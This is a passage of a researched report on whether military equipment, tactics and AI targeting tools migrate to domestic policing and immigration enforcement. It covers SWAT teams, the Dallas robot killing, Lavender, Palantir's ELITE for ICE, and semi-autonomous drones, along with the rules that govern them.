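This is the most credible design of the group, but it tests the effect of a small change. Police returned 126 tracked armoured vehicles, 138 grenade launchers and 1,623 bayonets, according to the Defense Logistics Agency, which had stopped issuing the grenade launchers in 1999. They kept their surplus rifles and wheeled armoured vehicles. The recall also can't show whether the equipment had already changed officers' habits, because those habits could persist after the equipment was returned.

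### SWAT teams

Another way around the faulty records is to study the units that would be most likely to use military methods. *Militarization fails to enhance police safety or reduce crime but may harm* (Mummolo, 2018) examines SWAT teams, which often receive advanced combat training and have a command structure modelled on military special forces. Mummolo followed about 9,000 police agencies in 2000, 2004 and 2008. Around 29 percent of them gained or lost a SWAT team in that time, so he could compare the same agency with and without one.

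In the simpler model, gaining a SWAT team was associated with 6.5 percent more violent crime. When Mummolo let each agency have its own trend, the estimate fell to 4.3 percent and was no longer statistically significant. He found no sign that teams made officers safer. The results make a large benefit hard to believe, but they don't show that SWAT teams cause crime. Agencies chose whether to form a team, so some of the selection problem remains.

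Police in Maryland mostly used SWAT teams, which are meant for emergencies, to search homes. A state law, since expired, required police to record every SWAT deployment, and Mummolo obtained the records of about 8,200 deployments over five years. Police were serving a search warrant in 91 percent of them, and only 5 percent involved a barricaded suspect. They forced their way in 68 percent of the time and fired a shot 1.2 percent of the time. Deployments were more common in areas with more Black residents, and this remained true after he controlled for crime and social conditions in the three large jurisdictions with suitable data. Maryland may not represent the whole country.

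Mummolo also tested public reactions in two survey experiments. Everyone read the same short news article about a police chief who wanted a bigger budget, with a randomly chosen photograph. In the larger survey, of 4,465 people, support for more patrols in respondents' own neighbourhoods was 3.2 points lower on a 100-point scale among those who saw officers with assault rifles and an armoured vehicle than among those who saw officers in ordinary uniforms. Support for police funding was about two points lower. These effects are small, but each person saw only one photograph.

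### The boomerang thesis

The idea that states bring home the methods they use abroad predates this research. In *Discourse on Colonialism* (1950), the Martinican poet and politician Aimé Césaire argued that the Nazis had applied to Europeans what European states had long done to colonised peoples. In a 1976 lecture in Paris, the philosopher Michel Foucault made the broader claim that colonial methods of rule had returned to shape institutions in the West. Both arguments were historical, and neither offered a mechanism that researchers could test against police records.

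Coyne and Hall argue that means of control used abroad come home through people, skills and tools. Soldiers and officials who were good at controlling a foreign population take jobs in domestic agencies and bring their methods with them, and equipment meant for use abroad becomes available domestically.

The 1033 programme clearly fits part of the tool-based mechanism, since it transfers military equipment to police. Masera's study begins with the vast quantities of equipment that came back from Iraq and Afghanistan, and Bove and Gavrilova's method works only because military spending abroad leads to more surplus for American police. For the thesis to hold, the equipment must also change how police behave. Delehanty and colleagues found that it did and Harris and colleagues found that it didn't, but both relied on records that Lowande showed to be faulty. The effect of the equipment on police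 violence is therefore unknown, and the evidence doesn't justify the common assumption that using armoured vehicles makes officers think like soldiers.

SWAT teams are better evidence for the thesis, and they involve people and skills more than tools. Los Angeles formed its team in the late 1960s under Daryl Gates, later the city's police chief. John Nelson, the officer who proposed it, had served with the Marines in Vietnam. SWAT teams meet three parts of the four-part test for migration: the military had such units first, police adopted them later, and there is a known route between the two. The fourth part is less clear, because police might have created them anyway. They had domestic reasons to, including the 1966 shooting at the University of Texas, where a gunman in a tower killed more than a dozen people while patrol officers struggled to reach him.

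The form of the SWAT team seems to have come from the military, but its routine use to search homes came mostly from civilian policy. Mummolo attributes the growth in SWAT searches to the war on drugs, which American politicians chose for domestic reasons. This fits Coyne and Hall's account better than Césaire's, because they hold that methods return home only under certain conditions.

### A robot that killed

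The same question applies to police robots, a capability closer to AI. On 7 July 2016 a gunman in Dallas killed five police officers and took cover in a college building. After hours of negotiation and shooting, police attached about a pound of plastic explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it to the other side of a wall from him and detonated the explosive, killing him. It was probably the first time American police had deliberately killed someone with a robot.

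Killing by remote control was new for the police, but the robot had no targeting autonomy. Officers chose the target, steered the machine and set off the explosive.

Bomb-disposal robots spread from the military to the police. The British Army developed an early one in 1972 to deal with car bombs in Northern Ireland, and police bomb squads later bought similar machines. It is much harder to show that the tactic of using a robot to kill a gunman with explosives also came from the military. According to the defence analyst Peter Singer, American soldiers in Iraq had put mines on small robots to kill insurgents, so soldiers probably did it first. But the Dallas police chief, David Brown, described a plan that his officers improvised that night. There is no evidence that they had learned it from Iraq, and they might have thought of it independently.

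Brown defended the decision by saying that any other approach would have put his officers in grave danger. The main objection is that the law usually allows police to kill only when someone's life is under immediate threat. A robot's operator is out of danger, so police have more time to try something else. Bystanders may still be at risk, though, and in Dallas the gunman had already shown that he would kill. A grand jury decided in 2018 not to charge any officers.

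### San Francisco votes twice

Dallas police used their tactic without any prior vote, but a 2021 California law led San Francisco's elected supervisors to vote on a similar one. The law requires police to have a written policy on how they will use military equipment, and their local elected body must approve it at a public meeting. The law counts remotely controlled ground vehicles as military equipment, whether police got them from the Pentagon or bought them commercially.

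San Francisco's police already had robots for bomb disposal and reconnaissance. When they drafted their military equipment policy in 2022, city supervisor Aaron Peskin added a sentence forbidding the use of robots for force against any person. The police replaced it with one that allowed robots to use deadly force if lives were in imminent danger and the danger outweighed any other force option. They said they had no plans to fit the robots with guns but might use them to deliver explosives, as Dallas police had.

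The supervisors approved this on 29 November by eight votes to three. After a week of protests and national news coverage, they reversed themselves on 6 December, temporarily banning lethal force by robots and sending the question back to a committee. Across the bay, Oakland's police had discussed arming a robot with a shotgun that autumn and dropped the idea when it became public. Boston Dynamics and five other robotics companies had promised in October 2022 not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots.

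The federal rules on surplus equipment could not have settled any of this. They govern what the Pentagon hands over, and a police force that arms a robot it bought itself is outside them. They have also changed direction repeatedly, as the Defense Logistics Agency's account shows:

| Date | Change to the federal programme |
|---|---|
| May 2015 | Obama's ban on tracked armoured vehicles, grenade launchers, bayonets and some other items takes effect |
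| August 2017 | Trump revokes it |
| Defence law for 2021 | Congress bans transfers of bayonets, most grenades, weaponised tracked vehicles and weaponised drones |
| May 2022 | Biden bans silencers and restricts vehicles that have no commercial use |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order |
| April 2025 | Trump orders officials to increase the supply of surplus equipment to police |

The restrictions that Congress wrote into law have outlasted those that presidents imposed by order. The order of April 2025 has not returned transfers to their level of a decade earlier. Transfers in the 2025 fiscal year were worth $164 million at original prices, compared with nearly $800 million in 2014, when the armed forces were leaving Afghanistan.

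San Francisco's public vote covered how police could use equipment as well as whether they could have it. Police had to state in writing when they would let a robot kill someone, which gave opponents a specific sentence to object to. The federal programme also requires a local authority's consent, but only to the request for equipment, and it lets police write their own rules for using it.

Public votes do not always restrict the police. In their first vote, the supervisors approved lethal robots by a wide margin. In March 2024, San Francisco voters passed Proposition E, which lets police use new surveillance technology for up to a year before they submit a policy for approval.

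## Scored lists of people, from counterinsurgency to deportation

Armies and civilian agencies increasingly use software to decide whom to target. The software combines records about people and shows an officer a ranked list or a map. A police force can buy it from a company, so a military method of choosing targets could reach the police without any transfer of surplus equipment.

### From records to a list

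Most of these systems work in five steps:

1. The agency merges records from separate databases, such as phone accounts, arrests and car registrations. The software has to work out which records belong to the same person, and it may mistake two people with the same name for one.
2. The software links people to one another and to places, for instance through a shared address or phone number.
3. It gives each person or place a score. Some systems add up points that officials have chosen. Others learn from examples which records resemble those of known suspects.
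4. It shows an operator the highest scores as a ranked list or as pins on a map.
5. Someone decides whether to approve action against a person on the list.

False alarms are already a problem for face recognition in crowds, and they multiply when software searches a whole country. In 2012 the NSA tested a model that looked for al-Qaeda couriers in the phone records of 55 million people in Pakistan, according to slides that Edward Snowden leaked. When the cut-off was set to catch half of the known couriers, the model also wrongly flagged 0.18 percent of other people, which would be about 99,000 of the 55 million. It gave one of its highest scores to Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose job included travelling to interview militants. No public document shows that the agency used the model to choose anyone to kill.

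### Maven and Lavender

Armies fighting insurgents want scored lists of people because their enemies live among civilians and rarely wear uniforms. In Afghanistan, NATO forces kept a list of people to capture or kill, but staff nominated and ranked the names largely by hand, and a board of officers reviewed them.

The Pentagon's Project Maven automated an earlier stage of this work. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) describes how it started in 2017 as a pilot project with Google, Palantir and other companies to pick out people and objects in drone footage and satellite images. Google left after its employees protested. The current version, the Maven Smart System, also draws on phone locations, social media and radar, and the Army has used it to see the battlefield and help choose targets. The Pentagon plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion on it through 2029, almost three times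 what it budgeted in 2024.

Public accounts of Maven mostly concern vehicles, buildings and launch sites, and none shows that it scores individual people. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers could identify a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven's rate was about 60 percent and fell below 30 percent in snow. Officers at US Central Command said that a person checked whatever the software suggested.

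In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to rate almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said the army had trained Lavender on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often could raise a person's rating. Early in the war, Lavender reportedly marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

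According to these officers, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the names by hand and found about 90 percent of them correct, and the army then approved Lavender for general use. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Some of the mistakes involved police officers and rescue workers, whose communication patterns resembled those of militants.

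The Israeli army denied much of this, saying that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. However, in a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of AI at the army's signals intelligence unit had described software that ranked people by their similarity to known militants. He said it had helped to find commanders of Hamas missile squads in 2021, and that people made the final decisions. His lecture contradicts the army's denial that it scores people, but does not show how carefully anyone checked the results.

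The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* describes Lavender as a system for high-precision targeting, but a weapon that hits the intended house can still kill someone the army mistook for a militant. Toh and Ayoub write that errors in AI-generated intelligence about militants' identities and locations contributed to Israeli strikes that killed scores of civilians.

### Predictive policing in Los Angeles

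Military money helped develop software for American police, but the software did not begin as a military tool. In 2011 George Mohler, Jeffrey Brantingham and colleagues published a way to forecast burglaries, which they adapted from models of earthquakes, in which one tremor makes others nearby more likely. The research offices of the US Army, Navy and Air Force helped pay for the work, as did the civilian National Science Foundation.

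In simplified form, the expected rate of burglary at a given place and time is

λ = μ + Σ g(*d*, *t*)

where μ is the usual rate at that place and g is the extra risk from each earlier burglary, which shrinks with its distance *d* and the time *t* since it happened. Suppose a block normally has one burglary every 100 days, a rate of 0.01 a day. If a burglary next door adds 0.03 and that extra risk halves each week, the rate jumps to 0.04 and falls to 0.025 a week later. Criminologists already knew that burglars often return to the same street.

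The team tested its model on burglaries in Los Angeles, and some members also applied the method to civilian deaths in Iraq. Researchers thus adapted mathematics from earthquake science to both policing and war at about the same time. Brantingham and Mohler helped found PredPol, which sold forecasts to police from 2012. Its software used only the type, place and time of past crimes to mark squares about 500 feet wide where officers should patrol. It did not score individuals.

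The developers' own trials produced the best results, and several of the researchers had a financial interest in PredPol. Across tests in Los Angeles and the English county of Kent, the squares the algorithm picked captured 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as those picked by human analysts. In a randomised trial in Los Angeles, patrols guided by the algorithm were associated with an average 7.4 percent reduction in crime. Randomisation makes this better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, but nobody independent reproduced the result in Los Angeles. In 2019 the police department's inspector general could not tell whether the software had reduced crime. The Markup later compared 23,631 of PredPol's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with police records, and fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type.

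The evidence about bias is mixed. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran the published algorithm on drug crimes that Oakland police had recorded. It would have directed police to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although surveys suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates. PredPol replied that it did not forecast drug crime. Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of arrests between days when Los Angeles police used the algorithm and days when they used analysts' maps. This suggests that the algorithm did not make existing practice more biased, but that practice may already have been biased. In 2021 The Markup and Gizmodo analysed 5.9 million predictions for 38 police forces and found that the software concentrated patrols in poorer areas with more Black and Latino residents. Those areas may have had more crime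 reports, but police also record more crime where they patrol more.

Los Angeles dropped PredPol in April 2020. The police chief, Michel Moore, said the reason was its cost during the pandemic, though local activists had campaigned against it for years. The company renamed itself Geolitica and closed in 2023.

A different Los Angeles programme, LASER, is much closer to Lavender because it scored people. It began in 2011 with money from the Justice Department. Analysts gave a person five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, a past arrest with a handgun, and a history of violent crime. Each contact with police added another point. The sociologist Sarah Brayne, who spent time with the department, pointed out that this could create a feedback loop, because officers looked for people with high scores and each stop raised the person's score.

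In 2019 the inspector general reported that 44 percent of the people in the LASER database had at most one arrest for a violent crime, and the department ended the programme that April. Chicago's police had a similar list, which grew out of civilian research on how shootings spread through social networks. A RAND evaluation of its 2013 version found that being on the list did not change people's chances of being shot, but that they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Police may have used the list to find suspects after a crime rather than to prevent one.

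### Palantir's customers

LASER's analysts used software from Palantir, the company that now supplies the Maven Smart System. In 2003, Peter Thiel and Palantir's other founders thought that the methods PayPal used to catch fraud could also catch terrorists. The CIA's investment fund invested in the company, and intelligence analysts spent years helping to shape the product. Palantir then sold to the Army and to police departments in Los Angeles, New York and New Orleans. New Orleans police used the software from 2012 to trace gang members' connections, and several city council members learned of it from a news report in 2018.

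Palantir has also worked for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), since the first Obama administration. One early product, FALCON, let agents in the field look up people's names, known locations and vehicles, according to AFSC (2026), a factsheet by a Quaker organisation that campaigns against the company's work. Palantir mainly supported criminal investigations, such as those into smuggling, until 2025, when ICE began paying it to build tools for deportation.

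### What ELITE scores and who decides

One of these tools is Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement (ELITE). 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, published in January 2026, drew on ICE's user guide, contract records and an officer's sworn testimony. ELITE shows possible deportation targets on a map. An officer can select them one at a time or draw a shape on the map to select everyone inside it. The officer then sees a file for each person, with a photograph, date of birth, immigration number and address.

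ELITE gives a person's address a score out of 100 for how likely it is to be current, based on where ICE got the address and how recent it is. The guide's examples are 98.95 and 77.25. A high score does not mean that the person is dangerous or that ICE may deport them. Address sources include the Department of Health and Human Services and a product called CLEAR, probably Thomson Reuters's commercial database of that name.

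Officers choose the targets, supervisors approve the selections, and the guide tells officers to confirm that each person is removable before acting. DHS describes ELITE more narrowly in *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, an entry in its 2025 AI inventory. According to the entry, ELITE uses commercial language models to extract addresses from documents such as warrants and criminal records, and officers review the results. For this reason, DHS decided that ELITE was not "high-impact", a category for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. According to FedScoop, ELITE was one of 46 AI uses that DHS presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) explains that the decision probably frees ICE from federal risk-management requirements.

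DHS may have described the language models correctly, but officers use the whole application, including the map. In a letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Palantir (2026) said the tool was meant to find specific people who met the criteria for removal, not places where many such people might live. EFF replied that the user guide includes instructions for turning off filters and displaying every target in a "Special Operations" dataset, which contains groups that ICE's leadership has chosen.

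The testimony also conflicts with Palantir's account. In October 2025 ICE officers waited outside an apartment complex in Woodburn, Oregon, and later broke the window of a van and arrested a 45-year-old woman. One of the officers testified that ELITE showed how many people were likely to be in an area, and that officers would go where there were more people. The officer said a single pin on the map with a 10 percent chance of being right was not worth a visit.

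According to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*, officers testified that a person could appear on the map merely for having an "immigration nexus". That could include a lawful immigrant who had become a citizen. An officer also said that ELITE's leads were "generally speaking" not accurate. Officers had checked the van's number plate and decided its owner was on a target list, but they followed it without first establishing who was driving. They then photographed the woman and ran a face recognition search, which returned only possible matches.

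Supervisors' approval offers little protection in such a case. Supervisors approve names on a list, but the software helped send officers to a neighbourhood, where they could arrest people no supervisor had selected.

### ELITE in late 2026

In *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, Loftus (2026) cites five ICE officials who said the agency was still using ELITE in September 2026 and had put it on every deportation officer's phone. New officers could use it before they had passed their background checks. ICE had not published the privacy assessment that the law requires. Later that month, Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues wrote that the public still had no reliable information on ELITE's accuracy, its exact data sources or how much human review it gets.

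ICE has meanwhile tried to add data. In August, *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* (Cox, 2026) reported that the agency planned to put records from the data broker LexisNexis into a Palantir system. Documents from July described voter records from six states as awaiting entry into ELITE, according to *ICE tried to share voter data with Palantir* (Turner, 2026), which summarizes reporting by Democracy Docket. A source familiar with the matter denied that ICE or Palantir had ever added them.

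Palantir's role at ICE is also growing beyond ELITE. *ICE scraps visa vetting system recompete in favor of Palantir Foundry* (Kimery, 2026) reported in October that the agency had cancelled a planned competition for its visa vetting system and would move the work to Foundry, a platform that Palantir also sells to ordinary companies.

### The same error rate with different consequences

If Lavender's reported error rate of 10 percent held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were not militants. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name would take about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days, to check them all. The error rate comes from the army's own check of a sample, as anonymous officers described it, and depends on who counts as a militant. It doesn't measure how many militants the system missed.

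Now suppose that a civilian agency has a list of 37,000 people and that 10 percent of the names on it are wrong. How much harm this causes depends on what the agency does to people on the list, how many mistakes it catches beforehand and how many it can correct afterwards. If *N* is the length of the list, *e* the share of wrong names, *c* the share of mistakes caught before action and *a* the share corrected afterwards, the number of people who suffer the final consequence wrongly is

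*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*) × (1 − *a*)

The table uses invented values of *c* and *a* for two civilian lists and a military one.

| | Letter threatening to stop a benefit | Arrest for deportation | Air strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong names on the list | 3,700 | 3,700 | 3,700 |
| Caught before action | None | Half | Half |
| People wrongly acted against | 3,700 | 1,850 | 1,850 |
| Corrected on appeal | 95 percent | 90 percent | None |
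| Final mistakes | 185 people lose a benefit | 185 people deported | 1,850 people attacked |

The first two columns end with the same number, but the mistakes are not equally bad. The agency can repay a benefit, while someone it has wrongly deported may have lost a job and been separated from their children. People who win their appeals suffer too. If each of the 1,850 people wrongly arrested, including those a judge later released, spent ten days in detention, they would lose 18,500 days in total.

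An appeal also has to be usable. The US government does not have to pay for a lawyer in deportation cases, so many people face a judge without one. If only half of the wrongly arrested got the mistake corrected, 925 people would be wrongly deported instead of 185. An air strike cannot be appealed, so any mistake has to be caught beforehand. A 20-second check might be tolerable before sending a letter that people can answer, but it is a very weak safeguard before a killing.

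The 10 percent rate can't be applied to ELITE, because ELITE's score measures how likely an address is to be current. If a score of 77.25 were a true probability, about 23 in every 100 addresses with that score would be out of date. Officers might then knock on a stranger's door, but the 23 percent would not be the share of listed people who were legally in the country. ICE has published neither that share nor the share of addresses that are out of date.

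### Whether a targeting norm migrated

Ranking people by risk was a civilian practice before it was a military norm. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners on 21 factors to predict who would break parole, and the state's prisons soon began to use such predictions. Fair, Isaac and Company was selling credit scores to lenders by the end of the 1950s. New York's police commanders were using computer maps of crime in 1994, long before Maven. LASER's points are much closer to Burgess's than to Lavender's machine learning, and PredPol's squares came from earthquake science and crime mapping.

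The software for merging and linking records is a stronger example of migration. Intelligence agencies used Palantir's products before police and ICE did, and contracts document their spread from one customer to the next. But the idea came from catching payment fraud, and banks and police would probably have bought something similar without the CIA. The capability seems to have moved from commercial to intelligence use and then to civilian security agencies, and the intelligence agencies paid for much of its improvement.

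Customers can use the same software under different rules about who may approve a target. In its letter, Palantir describes each customer's copy as legally, technically and operationally separate. The company says it has built principles from the law of war into its military platform. For its work with ICE, it instead cites privacy law and logs of everything users do. Critics doubt that these safeguards are enough.

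A more plausible candidate for a military norm that may have reached ICE is the habit of approving people quickly because a computer suggested them. Israeli officers described pressure to produce more targets, and an ICE agent testified to verbal orders to aim for eight arrests per team per day. ELITE's user guide refers to "high-value targets", a phrase familiar from counterterrorism. Yet nobody has published a contract, training manual or career history showing that ICE took its approval practices from an army. *‘Domestic Terrorism’* (Ahmed 2026) reports that Palantir researched protest prediction for the US Army before it agreed to build ICE's platform. That history makes the company a possible route for such habits, but it isn't evidence that Palantir passed any on. According to 404 Media, immigrant-rights lawyers are suing for ICE's training material and its messages with Palantir, which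 could provide better evidence.

ICE's practices also have domestic explanations. The White House adviser Stephen Miller publicly set a goal of 3,000 immigration arrests a day, and police have long used arrest quotas. Mass immigration sweeps are also old. Joseph Swing, a retired Army general, led the best-known one, in 1954, so people may have brought military methods into immigration enforcement decades before software did. That would fit Coyne and Hall's boomerang thesis, but it would mean that ELITE sped up an existing practice rather than introducing it.

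ELITE also has much less targeting autonomy than a machine that strikes without approval, since officers decide where to go and whom to arrest. Civilian law requires them to base an arrest on more than a match on a screen. In February 2026 a federal judge, Mustafa Kasubhai, ordered immigration agents in Oregon to stop making arrests without a warrant unless the person was likely to escape (NHPR, *ICE can't make warrantless arrests in Oregon unless there's risk of escape*, 2026). He found that ICE had probably been breaking the law by arresting people without assessing whether each of them was likely to escape. The government appealed on 6 April (Yoder, *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*, 2026). The order covers only arrests in Oregon and does not stop ICE from using ELITE to decide where to send its officers.

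## Small drones that follow a target by themselves

Unlike ELITE, a small armed drone can combine the search, the decision and the attack in one machine, which makes it the most direct test of whether targeting autonomy moves from armies to civilians. Its work has four parts:

1. Finding: software picks out objects in the camera image and labels them, for example as a person or a truck.
2. Following: the drone keeps one object in view and steers to stay with it.
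3. Choosing: someone or something decides which object to act against.
4. Applying force: the drone explodes, fires or otherwise attacks.

Even a toy drone may be able to find and follow a person, but full targeting autonomy means choosing a person and attacking without anyone's approval.

### Consumer drones could follow people before the war

In March 2016 the Chinese company DJI began selling the Phantom 4 for $1,399. Its owner could tap a cyclist on a screen, and the drone would use his appearance to follow him while avoiding obstacles in front of it. Two years later the American start-up Skydio released the R1, which used 13 cameras to follow a runner between trees. Drones that could find and follow a target were therefore on sale to consumers about six years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

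Weapons had followed targets for much longer. The US Air Force's Maverick missile, in service from 1972, could home in on the television image of a tank that a pilot had selected. But there is no known link between missiles like this and the Phantom, which depended on cheap phone components and open research in computer vision. The US military funded some of that research. Skydio's founders had worked on autonomous flight at MIT with grants from the US Army and Navy, and the Navy's research office helped fund YOLO, a popular open-source program for finding objects in images. YOLO's lead developer, Joseph Redmon, gave up computer-vision research in 2020, partly because of its military uses.

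When war came to Ukraine, technology moved mostly from civilian to military use, a process called spin-on. Ukrainian engineers saved time and money by building on open-source vision software, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar's 2025 report for CSIS, a Washington think tank. Civilian volunteer groups such as Victory Drones also worked to make AI targeting cheaper, according to War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal. The founder of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian firm that makes guidance modules, had earlier co-founded a pet camera company.

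*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern more widely. Many of the AI-enabled weapons it lists, from drones to ships, rely on models and tools from civilian research.

### What happens when the radio link fails

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by watching live video from the drone's camera. The link often fails near the end of the flight because the enemy jams it or hills and buildings block it as the drone descends. With last-stage guidance, the pilot flies towards the target and selects it on the screen. If the link then fails, software on the drone keeps the target in view and steers towards it. The software covers the last 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can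 kill more Russians*.

The drone follows the target and often helps find it, but a person has chosen the target and approved the attack. Losing the link to the pilot removes one safeguard, because the pilot can no longer call off the attack if an ambulance stops beside the target.

### Who supplied the figures

The most widely quoted figures come from Bondar's report. Autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that reached their targets from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent, and units needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The two claims are consistent, because a unit needs 1/*p* drones on average if each drone succeeds with probability *p*. That is 5 to 10 drones at the lower rates and fewer than 1.5 at the higher ones.

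Bondar based the report on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, not on a controlled trial. Manufacturers have a reason to quote their best results, and units may save guided drones for easier targets. Ukrainian forces also counted near misses within a "reasonable radius" as successes.

The Fourth Law's module reportedly costs about $50 and makes strikes up to four times as successful, but a much smaller improvement would justify its price. Suppose an FPV drone costs $500 and succeeds 15 percent of the time, so each success costs about $3,300. The module raises the price of the drone to $550, so it is worth buying if it raises the success rate to just 17 percent. More expensive systems need a larger improvement. In 2025 the company Auterion announced a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million to send 33,000 guidance kits to Ukraine,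 or roughly $1,500 each. If a drone with such a kit costs $2,000, it has to succeed 60 percent of the time to break even.

Guided drones were still rare in 2024. Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features that year, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million drones its factories built. Auterion's order alone was more than three times as large as that purchase. *Ukranian Drones* quotes a manufacturer's pamphlet that lists more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025 for another model, the Bumblebee, but that count does not show how many succeeded.

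There is less evidence of drones that choose their own targets. Bondar told Nover in 2025 that Ukraine had not deployed "killer robots" (*In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). However, the Ukrainian company Saker, which began by developing AI for small businesses such as farms, said in 2023 that its drones had carried out a few attacks without human oversight. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. Neither source is neutral, since Saker was promoting a product and Ukraine was describing an enemy's weapon. In November 2026 ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reported activists' view that armies had used such drones in a few places but had not deployed them widely.

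### What the Pentagon requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and last revised in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The current text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might exercise this judgment beforehand, by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to release a weapon, so the directive does not require a person to approve every shot.

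The directive distinguishes weapons by who chooses the target. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only targets an operator has selected, and this category includes "fire and forget" missiles, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) explains. A Ukrainian drone that follows a truck its pilot has picked would count as semi-autonomous, even with no radio link.

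Many autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Some defensive systems are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the review when the military need is urgent. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Either the Pentagon was not trying to build weapons that required it, or it had found ways to avoid it.

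On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a hurried revision and asked how the Pentagon would reduce them if it shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment. The deadline was 3 September, but no new text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest known.

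Congress was also considering its own rules, partly in response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over safeguards against such weapons. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), a Senate committee approved a draft defence law that would make the phrase about human judgment more specific and legally binding. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the weapon would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The House version left more to the Pentagon's discretion.

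Last-stage guidance is meant to keep working after the operator loses contact with the drone, so it is hard to combine with the ability to stop the weapon. A designer could set limits in advance, such as confining the drone to a small area and a flight of a few seconds. Whether these limits satisfy the rule would depend on how officials interpret it.

The Pentagon is meanwhile preparing to use many more drones. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command and cited Ukraine as a lesson in the need to adapt quickly (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to a memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

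### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Any of the treaty's 128 member states can block a decision, because decisions require consensus. In September 2026 an expert group adopted its report after three years of work, according to a United Nations transcript. Later that month the Ukrainian news agency УНН reported in *США та росія послабили правила для бойового ШІ* (2026) that the draft rules no longer required a person to check each target before a strike.

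When the members met in Geneva in November, Austria, Brazil and five other countries wanted to start negotiating a binding agreement. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported this or were open to it. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. On 21 November the conference agreed only to ask the experts to "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and left open whether it would be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

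Even a binding agreement would not directly govern police drones, because the convention applies to armed conflict. Directive 3000.09 applies only to the US Defense Department. A police force that wanted a drone to choose and attack suspects would instead be subject to several other rules.

International law is sometimes stricter for soldiers than for police. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids armies to use tear gas or pepper spray as a method of warfare but allows police to use them.

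### Police and border drones

Police were sending drones to emergency calls before the drone war in Ukraine. Chula Vista, California, began the best-known programme in 2018, using commercial drones that often arrive before a patrol car. A remote pilot flies the drone and sends video to the officers. The video can prevent mistakes, for instance by showing that a reported gun is a cigarette lighter. The flights also put a police camera above people who have nothing to do with the call. *Wired* analysed nearly 10,000 of the city's flights in 2024 and found that residents of poorer neighbourhoods were more exposed to the drones.

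Some police forces now use sensors to help decide where to send drones. New York's police began sending drones to gunshot-detection alerts in 2024. Earlier that year, the city comptroller had found that only 8 to 20 percent of these alerts in the months sampled were confirmed as shootings. An unreliable sensor can therefore direct police attention to a street, though officers still decide whom to stop. This is closer to how ELITE influences where ICE officers go than to an autonomous weapon.

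Border surveillance is a clearer example of spin-off. Since 2005, US Customs and Border Protection has flown unarmed versions of the Predator B, a military drone, that keep its cameras and long flight time. The agency bought them from the military's manufacturer and probably would not have developed such an aircraft itself. Its inspector general reported in 2015 that each flight hour cost $12,255 and found little evidence that the drones had made the border more secure.

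Anduril, founded in 2017, took its technology in the opposite direction, from civilian to military use. A civilian security agency was an early customer for one of its first products, a tower that uses AI to spot people and vehicles near the border and alert agents. Anduril then developed the same software platform for military drones and air defence, and armies later bought the capability.

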